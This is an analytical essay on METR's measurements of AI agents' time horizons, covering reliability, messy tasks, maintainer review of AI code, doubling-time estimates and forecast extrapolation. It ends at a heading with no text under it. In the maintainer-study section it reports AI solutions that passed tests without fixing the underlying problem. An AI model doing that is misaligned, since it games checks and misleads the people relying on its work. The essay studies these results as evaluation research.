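For the newest models, the 50 percent horizon has lost much of its advantage in precision. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite and had a very wide confidence interval. Its 80 percent horizon was 70 minutes, and METR had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon and both double every four months, a suite that can measure horizons up to 16 hours can track the 80 percent horizon for about nine months longer.

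How much reliability a user needs depends mainly on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, checking its attempt takes c hours, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails. The expected human time is c + (1 − p)H, so delegating saves time if c is less than pH. For a two-hour task with a 15-minute check, the person spends an average of 75 minutes at 50 percent success and 39 minutes at 80 percent. An agent that fails half the time is therefore still useful for software with good automatic tests. If checking takes an hour, the 50 percent agent saves no time, while the 80 percent agent still saves 36 minutes.

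If nobody checks the agent's work, delegation saves time only when (1 − p)L is less than H, where p is the agent's success rate, L is the hours needed to fix a failure, and H is the hours a person would need to do the task. At 50 percent success, fixing a failure can take up to twice as long as doing the task, and at 80 percent up to five times as long. If it takes 50 times as long, the agent has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon is therefore closer to measuring the work people can hand over, but it is still of little use for judging work where mistakes are hard to spot and take a long time to fix.

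A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argued that extra nines of reliability matter only for driving a car, because software and science don't require every step in a chain to succeed. Software that handles money or medical records does need that reliability, but the comment is a fair objection to treating 99 percent as the standard for human-level work. METR's human baseliners failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and according to the 444-billion-minute post, GPT-5 was more reliable than they were on tasks up to about 4.5 hours. Weak incentives may explain some of their failures, but few people would complete 99 percent of unfamiliar day-long tasks on the first attempt.

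A forecaster can use the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons to check whether predictions at the two thresholds agree. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours in 2030. At the usual ratio of about five, that implies a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, roughly the work week that The Information reported in November 2026. If that ratio also holds on the new tasks, models reached the 8-hour horizon about three years earlier than the experts expected. If the ratio is closer to ten, as it was for Opus 4.6, the models' 80 percent horizon is about four hours, one doubling short of the forecast.

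## How do agents perform on messy tasks?

METR uses "messiness" to mean features of real work that its tasks mostly lack, such as unclear goals, changing surroundings and having no automatic way to check the result. Agents do worse on messier work, probably by enough to shorten a model's time horizon several-fold. It is less clear whether they also improve more slowly on it, and that question matters more to anyone extrapolating the doubling time.

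### METR's messiness scores

For the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real tasks harder than test tasks, such as a limited resource, a novel situation, or an environment that changes while the agent works. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score from 0 to 16 by counting how many of the features it had. They did not score the single-step SWAA tasks, so the messiness results cover only models from 2023 onwards.

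Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

By a rough estimate, a model's time horizon on tasks as messy as METR's messiest one would be about a sixth of its horizon on tasks of average messiness. Near 50 percent success, METR's logistic curve falls by β/4 for each doubling of task length, or 15 percentage points at the average slope of 0.6. One point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, roughly the same as half a doubling. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and the messiest scored 8, a difference equivalent to about 2.6 doublings. The true ratio could easily be different, because the drop of 8 percentage points is an average over strong and weak models.

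Even the messiest tasks were less messy than ordinary research. By the paper's estimate, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 for messiness. If the same relation held up to a score of 12, a model with a two-hour horizon on average tasks would have a horizon of four or five minutes on work that messy, but nobody has tested whether it holds that far. Every task in the suite also had automatic scoring, so the comparison couldn't show how agents perform without it.

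Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and compared progress over time. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is the best-known evidence that messiness lowers performance without changing how fast it improves.

Transcripts of failed runs suggest why progress carried over to messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. An agent that notices when something has gone wrong should do better on any long task, messy or tidy. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, and agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information for themselves.

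The messiness score is crude. It gives every feature one point, though a changing environment may matter far more than a limited budget. Two tasks that both score five may have no features in common. If only one kind of messiness hurt agents' performance, combining all 16 features into one score could hide its effect.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested the effect of automatic scoring more directly by grading the same work in two ways. Algorithmic scoring runs tests on the agent's code. Holistic scoring measures whether a person would accept and use the code.

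METR selected 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, and the maintainers' version came with 26 tests.

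An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests. It passed all of an issue's tests in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could have merged (added to the project) without substantial extra work.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
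|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for problems with the core function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. The tests therefore gave little information about the other problems. Every attempt had at least three of the five problems, so better documentation alone would not have made any attempt acceptable.

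Code that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one of the agent's attempts, or 26 minutes if the attempt had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and they leave out the time a person would spend finding the problems.

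The 38 percent success rate is close to the 43 percent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons imply for 1.3-hour tasks. The model's 50 percent horizon is 59 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes, which gives a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.7 per doubling of task length. METR concluded that the core logic of these issues was no harder than HCAST tasks of about an hour.

However, the 1.3 hours in that comparison is maintainers' time, while METR's horizons are based on the time newcomers take. On METR's internal code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If they had needed even five times as long here, the predicted success rate would have been 13 percent, below the range given by the study's margin of error. Newcomers may be less disadvantaged on these two projects, which are well documented and hold all their discussions in public.

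Holistic scoring gives a much shorter horizon than scoring by tests. None of the 15 attempts produced mergeable code, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18 percent. At a slope of 0.7, an 18 percent success rate on 1.3-hour tasks corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about 17 minutes, while the 38 percent rate of passing the tests corresponds to 48 minutes. The horizon for mergeable code was therefore probably at most about a third as long. The data set no lower limit on it, because no attempt succeeded.

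The size of the gap depends partly on the projects. Large, mature ones have strict rules about documentation, formatting and tests, and an agent might have done better on a small program for one person's use. METR used a basic scaffold and spent only a few hours improving the instructions, so giving the agent examples of each project's standards might have fixed many of the problems. On the other hand, METR chose issues with plenty of tests, which may be more clearly specified than most requests. The study also tested only one model, which was six months old when the results came out.

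### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison in which real maintainers reviewed solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that a program normally scores. Four maintainers from three of its projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems, without knowing who or what had written each one. The solutions came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025.

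Maintainers sometimes disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, all of which their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a score of 100, so a model whose solutions they accepted 34 percent of the time scored 50.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), a difference far too large to be due to chance. The gap appeared in all three projects.

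The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more solutions that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its remaining failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. Agents were evidently getting better at things the tests didn't measure, at least within Anthropic's series.

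METR does not think the gap is a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections for style. In other ways the comparison favoured AI, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which had been a problem in nearly every attempt in the 2025 study. The changes were also small, averaging 17 lines in the human versions, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. This may help explain why maintainers accepted about half of the passing solutions here, while METR's staff had accepted none.

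Automatic tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI warns that this can happen when tests are written for one particular change and are too strict. METR checked for this by showing maintainers some solutions that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems, so the tests' errors on this benchmark came mostly from being too lenient.

Maintainer scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), which METR considered weak evidence of a slower trend. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

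Another reason not to read much into the 9.6 points is that a constant gap in time horizons produces a changing gap in percentage points. Suppose maintainer review always divides a model's odds of success by 2.9, which reproduces the average gap in METR's data. At a slope of 0.6, this makes the model's horizon 3.4 times shorter. The doubling time is then the same under both ways of scoring, but the success rates change as follows.

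| Share passing the tests | Adjusted share maintainers accept | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 30% | 13% | 17 |
| 50% | 26% | 24 |
| 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 90% | 76% | 14 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

In METR's sample, the share of solutions passing the tests rose from 32 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainer scores are a constant fraction of test scores, the gap between them widens as test scores rise, even though both grow at the same proportional rate. Applying the same fraction to all five models makes maintainer scores rise about 6.5 points a year more slowly than test scores. That accounts for two thirds of the observed difference, and the rest is well within the margin of error.

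The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent. If the same constant factor applied to that model, maintainers would accept about 59 percent of its solutions, after the adjustment for human work. A much lower acceptance rate would be evidence that agents were improving more slowly at writing code that maintainers want than at passing tests. The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the study's acceptance rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

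### Work that no program can check

METR's evaluations of 2026 models still found weaknesses in open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and the set was not hard enough to establish the limit of its abilities. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which success metrics to use and which information to put first.

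Those errors are hard to catch automatically because they come before the work that a test would check. An agent that optimises the wrong measure can write flawless code and score highly on it. Seeing that the result is useless requires knowing what the project was for. One research task isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

For one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. This is close to METR's own work, so the reviewers knew what a useful evaluation looks like. Designing one also involves much of what automatic scoring leaves out, including picking an ability worth measuring, finding a task that tests it, and foreseeing how an agent might cheat.

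The results in the Newsroom America article seem to conflict. It reports no useful designs, but it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if they refer to different standards. A design could be competent enough to pass a minimum bar without being one METR's researchers would want to build and run. The rating also describes a model's overall performance, while the press's count concerns individual designs. This explanation is likely but not certain, because Newsroom America doesn't define the bar. Either way, the newest models were at best marginal at designing evaluations, though clearly better than those of a year before.

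A count of useful designs is a poor way to track that progress, because it stays at zero while designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, and may rise quickly once they become useful. A graded rating shows the improvement earlier. But two verbal ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon separate "clearly below" from "borderline above".

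It would also help to know how the reviewers would rate evaluations designed by people. In the maintainer study, reviewers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their own projects had once accepted. Researchers are probably at least as strict about ideas for new evaluations. If METR's staff would find only one in ten of their colleagues' first drafts useful, then a run of useless drafts from a model is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it first seems.

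Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes a different kind of judgement. A grader has to notice when a step doesn't follow, even if the argument is well written and uses the right vocabulary, and can't test the argument by running it like a program. The result doesn't show how well models would judge things on which experts agree more, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

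Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI had also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

### A lower level or a slower trend?

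These results could mean that messiness shortens every model's horizon by about the same factor, or that AI improves more slowly at work where it gets no fast, reliable feedback, so that the gap keeps growing. If the factor is constant, messy work lags by a fixed delay as long as the doubling time holds, so a forecaster who knows the factor can keep using the trend and add the delay.

A fixed delay can't convert the tidy-task horizon into the messy-task horizon if the two grow at different rates. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months on tidy tasks and every seven months on messy ones. The tidy horizon grows eightfold in a year and the messy one a little over threefold. If the two start out equal, the messy horizon is about 40 percent as long as the tidy one after a year, and 7 percent as long after three. METR's number could then keep doubling on schedule while becoming less and less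 informative about unsupervised work.

The best argument for a widening gap is that reinforcement learning favours work a program can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning tasks, where models work without external tools. Epoch AI thought this might be because developers had not focused their training on that kind of set-up. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

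Kwa and colleagues' finding of equal trends can't settle whether agents improve more slowly on messy tasks. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, before developers had expanded reinforcement learning as much as they have since. More importantly, a program could score even their messiest tasks, so developers could in principle have trained on tasks like them. If the lack of an automatic check slows progress, comparing two groups of automatically scored tasks wouldn't reveal it.

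The maintainer study avoids that problem, because maintainers judged things the tests didn't cover. Its five models cover the period in which reinforcement learning expanded, and their results fit a constant factor. But a difference of several points a year would also fit, so the results don't rule out a slower trend. The work was also only moderately messy. The problems were short and clearly described, and a maintainer's objections to a 17-line change are mostly about conventions that a model can learn from the surrounding code.

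Developers may also find ways to train on messier work. METR suggested in 2025 that language models could act as judges during training and reward qualities such as readable code. If such judges were reliable, the gap would be less likely to last. The philosophy task so far gives a reason to doubt AI judges on the most disputed questions, because a judge that misses a bad step in an argument would reward the model that wrote it. Judging documentation or code style is much easier, and Anthropic's models had already improved at code quality by late 2025.

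People need documentation and tidy code partly because they forget things and read slowly. An AI agent that can read a whole project in minutes might manage with less of both. If so, when a maintainer rejects an agent's code for lacking them, the practical problem is smaller than the rejection suggests. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, since clear code and good tests become more useful as a project grows, whoever is working on it.

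The evidence clearly shows that agents do much worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, but not that they improve more slowly on them. For code, a constant gap explains the data about as well as a widening one and is the simpler assumption. For choosing research directions or designing evaluations, there isn't yet enough data to prefer either. METR (2026) was similarly careful when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, limiting its claim of a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 to "verifiable tasks". Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects that trends on work that is hard to verify will remain difficult to establish.

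## How well established is the doubling time?

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and most of the recent estimates are between three and five months. Some of that difference is real acceleration, but some comes from starting the trend line later and from changing the tasks.

### How METR fits the trend

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons. AI Digest's survey question on the doubling time uses the same method over a shorter period. The current version of the first paper by Kwa and colleagues gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

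That interval of about 19 percent either way is much narrower than the interval for any single model's horizon, which has usually been a factor of two in each direction. It is narrower because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon but barely affects the slope of the trend. The same is true of most errors in the human completion times, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed.

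The slope is less reliable when the line covers a short period. Suppose METR fits a line to 11 evenly spaced models and the last model's horizon is twice as long as it should be. The error adds about 0.45 doublings to the line's total rise, however long the period is. This makes the doubling time 4 percent too short over six years with 11 doublings, and 13 percent too short over one year with three doublings.

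### The published estimates

The table compares estimates from Kwa and colleagues, METR's TH1.1 release, Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Estimates in days are converted to months at 30.4 days per month.

| Published | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
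| First paper, current version | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 6.8 months | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| First paper, current version | 2023 to early 2025 | TH1 without SWAA | 5.7 months | – |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | TH1 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | TH1 | 3.6 months | – |
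| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 2.9 months | – |
| February 2026 (Moss) | 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 3.7 to 5.1 |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | Includes TH2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 |

METR's headline doubling time fell from seven months to 4.3 and then to 3.6 in November, but the latest figure is very weak evidence that growth got faster during 2026. In January, METR had already estimated 2.9 months for models released since the start of 2024. The November figure is slower than that and identical to the TH1 figure for the same period. Its interval includes both 2.9 and 4.3 months but excludes the old seven-month rate, so it is good evidence that growth has stayed fast.

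Moss estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, instead of first calculating horizons and then fitting a line through them. Moss's agreement with METR is reassuring about the method but adds little independent evidence, because both analyses used the same runs on the same tasks.

### Start dates, tasks and models

METR's January release makes it possible to separate the effect of the start date from the effect of the tasks. Moving the start from 2019 to 2023 while keeping TH1 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Switching to TH1.1 while keeping the 2023 start shortens it to 131. On a logarithmic scale, the change of tasks accounts for nearly 60 percent of the apparent speed-up from "seven months" to "4.3 months", and the later start date accounts for the rest.

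METR notes that 131 days is inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones. Such a large change from replacing only some of the tasks supports METR's view that the new tasks have a different spread of difficulty.

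The fitted doubling time also depends on the models between the first and the last. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 289 on TH1 and from 3.5 minutes to 320 on TH1.1. Those two models alone give a doubling time of 5.6 months on TH1 and 5.0 on TH1.1, a much smaller difference than the fitted lines give. One reason is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 with the new tasks. That puts it almost level with the March version, which makes the fitted line to the later models steeper. METR also re-scored only 14 of its 33 models, so the two lines are fitted to slightly different sets of models.

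Evidence of real acceleration has to come from comparisons that hold the tasks fixed. On TH1, the doubling time is 109 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period. On TH1.1, it is 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they placed little confidence in a separate trend for them.

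This caution dates from exploratory work before the first paper, when METR found a doubling time of about six months for models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months for those from 2024 alone. Because moving the start date by a year changed the estimate by a factor of two, it was a poor basis for extrapolation. METR therefore wrote the very short SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to 2019, which gave a stable doubling time of seven months. In hindsight, the three-month figure was the better guide to 2026.

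Choosing a start date after looking at the graph can make a steady trend appear to accelerate, because a noisy line always has some stretch that is steeper than the rest. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier TH1.1 horizons in April 2026 and measured how well each one predicted the models of the next six months. It then added another model to the fitted data and repeated the test. Two separate straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the three measures where Epoch AI found acceleration, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

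Epoch AI also checked whether the acceleration depended on which models it counted. Its usual method counts only record-setting releases, so it repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then filled in values for every day, so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. The acceleration remained. However, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

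Together these results make acceleration around 2024 very likely, but it is much less clear whether there has been another since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If time horizons had sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would have fallen from three to four months to less than two, but November's figure was 3.6 months.

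The two findings can still be compatible. The index result is about one company, and a point on the index need not correspond to a fixed number of doublings. A trend line also averages over its whole period, so a recent change in speed shows up late and only in part. But forecasters who assume a two-month doubling time need evidence beyond the horizon trend, because two months is just outside the trend's 95 percent interval.

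### Why an exponential?

A doubling time only makes sense if growth is exponential. Kwa and colleagues compared an exponential curve with a linear one, in which the horizon rises by the same number of minutes each month, and a hyperbolic one, in which it reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation in log horizons, and the other two fitted poorly.

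Neither linear growth nor the simplest hyperbola fits the rise in the time horizon well. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Linear growth between those points would add about a minute and a half each month and give GPT-3 a horizon of over 20 minutes in mid-2020, but GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute. The simplest hyperbola is h = A/(T − t), where h is the horizon, t is the date and T is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. For h to grow 3,300-fold in 74 months, the time remaining before T must shrink 3,300-fold, so the horizon would have become infinite less than a day after o3's release.

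The logistic curve is harder to dismiss. METR also uses a logistic curve to calculate horizons, but here the curve describes growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. At horizon h, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − h/K), where r is the initial rate. At a horizon of two hours, a ceiling of 100 hours slows growth by 2 percent and a ceiling of 10,000 hours slows it by 0.02 percent. No one could tell those apart in METR's data. METR rejects the logistic because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Those are good reasons not to fit a logistic, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling.

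Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, but decided that 12 frontier models were too few to support the extra parameters. They also accepted that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if developers ever build one.

Moss fitted four shapes for the growth of ability to the TH1.1 results (a straight line, two accelerating curves and one with a ceiling), and all four fitted about equally well. With the straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, the horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032 (95 percent interval June 2031 to October 2033). With a quadratic, one of the accelerating curves, it reaches 125 years in December 2029 (interval July 2028 to March 2032). With the ceiling, it almost never reaches even one month.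 When Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

Kwa replied that the older models would help, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss added them and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The older data showed a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. Moss did not fit a line with a break in it, the shape that did best in Epoch AI's test.

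Forecasts depend on whether the trend has a kink, after which the doubling time stays at its new value until something else changes, or accelerates smoothly, in which case the doubling time keeps falling. Kwa and colleagues thought the faster growth since 2024 might come from training models to act as agents, and that this could be either a lasting change or a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, and automating AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that range, so the forces that could change the trend are more active than at any time covered by the data used to estimate it.

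For distant milestones, the choice of curve matters more than any estimate in the table. In his January note for METR, Kwa observed that, across plausible rates of acceleration, the AI Futures Project's forecast for the first Automated Coder ranges from 2028 to 2050. The choice hardly matters over the next two or three doublings. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, 2.2 doublings take 8 months at a constant pace, or 7.5 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

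### Are all doublings equally hard?

Even a perfectly straight line on METR's graph would not mean that models improve by the same amount with every doubling, because difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with human time. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that it does. The simpler of their two models is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human completion time, α is the AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all the AIs, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to setting f(x) = x. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never decreases, and estimate its shape from the data. Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows for similarities within task families and between repeated runs.

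The paper divides the 79 task families into five groups and predicts the results in each group from the other four. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the paper gives no reason to revise recent horizons.

The 50 percent horizon is the time at which f equals α/β. Because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability moves a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30.

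Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units inside it (the 0.2 is invented for illustration). Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, as does raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the first jump requires only about 0.7 units of ability and the second requires 3.3. Models that gain three units a year would make the first jump in under three months and the second in just over 13. The doubling time would rise from less than one month to four, even though the models improved at a constant rate.

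METR's published horizons are largely protected from this problem, which could have been serious for the trend since 2023 because models crossed that range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024. The straight-line method estimates each model's horizon from its results on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch has little influence. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and compared them with METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these estimates more closely than they matched the paper's own corrected horizons.

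The doubling time on METR's graph is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast models have improved, but the horizons in minutes are less reliable. A statement such as "the horizon went from 4 minutes to 15" describes a smaller change than it appears to. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. Their model does not use release dates, so it does not force the horizons to follow a trend.

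The same problem could return with longer tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so nobody knows the shape of f beyond that. If f flattens, horizons will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability, and if it steepens, horizons will appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian point out that checking the fit of a straight line would not reveal either case, and recommend plotting task difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

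### Extrapolating to 200 hours

METR's latest trend reaches a 50 percent time horizon of 200 hours, or five 40-hour work weeks, in July 2027, eight months after Kinniment and colleagues published the trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.7 in eight months, so the trend implies a horizon of about 43 hours in November 2026. It implies 4.3 hours a year earlier, reasonably close to the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1.

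Changing the doubling time also changes the line's estimate of today's horizon, because a fitted line is most certain near the middle of its data and pivots around that point. The last column of the table assumes that this midpoint is November 2025, at 4.3 hours. Keeping today's horizon at 43 hours and changing only the doubling time is the simplest way to include the uncertainty, but it ignores this effect.

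| Doubling time | Horizon in July 2027, starting from 43 hours | Date of 200 hours, starting from 43 hours | Date of 200 hours, starting from 4.3 hours in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 600 hours | April 2027 | November 2026 |
| 3.6 months | 200 hours | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 130 hours | October 2027 | February 2028 |

If the starting horizon is fixed, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time produces forecast dates that span only six months. If the trend line instead passes through a fixed point in November 2025, the dates span 15 months. In that case, the shortest doubling time in the interval would put the present horizon at about 220 hours and the longest at about 23, so a reliable measurement of today's best models would narrow the forecast considerably.

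In early 2025, the forecast date depended much less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculated that o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings short of one working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, that would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. Now that only 2.2 doublings remain to reach 200 hours, a factor-of-two error in the current horizon moves the date by 3.6 months, slightly more than moving the doubling time to either end of its interval would.

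The first paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The current trend reaches one month two years earlier, in June 2027. Kwa and colleagues also made a separate extrapolation using only growth from 2024 and 2025, which gave a probability of about half that the horizon would reach one month in late 2026 or 2027. They gave this extrapolation little weight because it was based on seven models, but the faster trend has held so far.

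## Can a question be resolved when models outgrow the tasks?

A forecast of a 200-hour horizon is only useful if somebody can measure one, and TH1.1 has no task over 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. METR can keep publishing figures from a saturated suite, and forecasting questions can keep resolving on them, but the answers will depend increasingly on statistical choices and the wording of the resolution rules.

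### Why the estimate becomes unstable

To locate a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a length beyond theirs, so METR has to extrapolate.

Suppose a suite has 20 long tasks that each take people 14 hours, and the logistic curve has its usual slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A model that passes a share p of these tasks has a horizon of 14 × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/0.6) hours.

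| Long tasks passed, out of 20 | Implied 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 hours |
| 12 | 22 hours |
| 14 | 37 hours |
| 16 | 69 hours |
| 18 | 177 hours |
| 19 | 420 hours |
| 20 | No finite limit |

With 20 tasks, going from 10 passes to 12 adds 8 hours to the horizon, while going from 16 to 18 adds 108 hours. Luck could easily produce either change. For a model with a true success rate of 80 percent, the standard error over 20 independent tasks is about 9 percentage points, and scores one standard error below and above that rate correspond to horizons of 39 and 157 hours.

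Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this point in early 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3) because METR calculates it by redrawing the tasks at random, and some draws contain very few long tasks that the model fails. With so few failures to lower the curve at long task lengths, those draws produce higher estimates. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months.

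Methods that don't assume a logistic curve can fail to produce a horizon when models outgrow the tasks. In a note on its modelling choices, METR tried a method that fits a separate short line around each task length. When it added random noise to the task lengths, some of the resulting curves never fell to 50 percent within the range of the task suite, so they gave no horizon.

### The correction of March 2026

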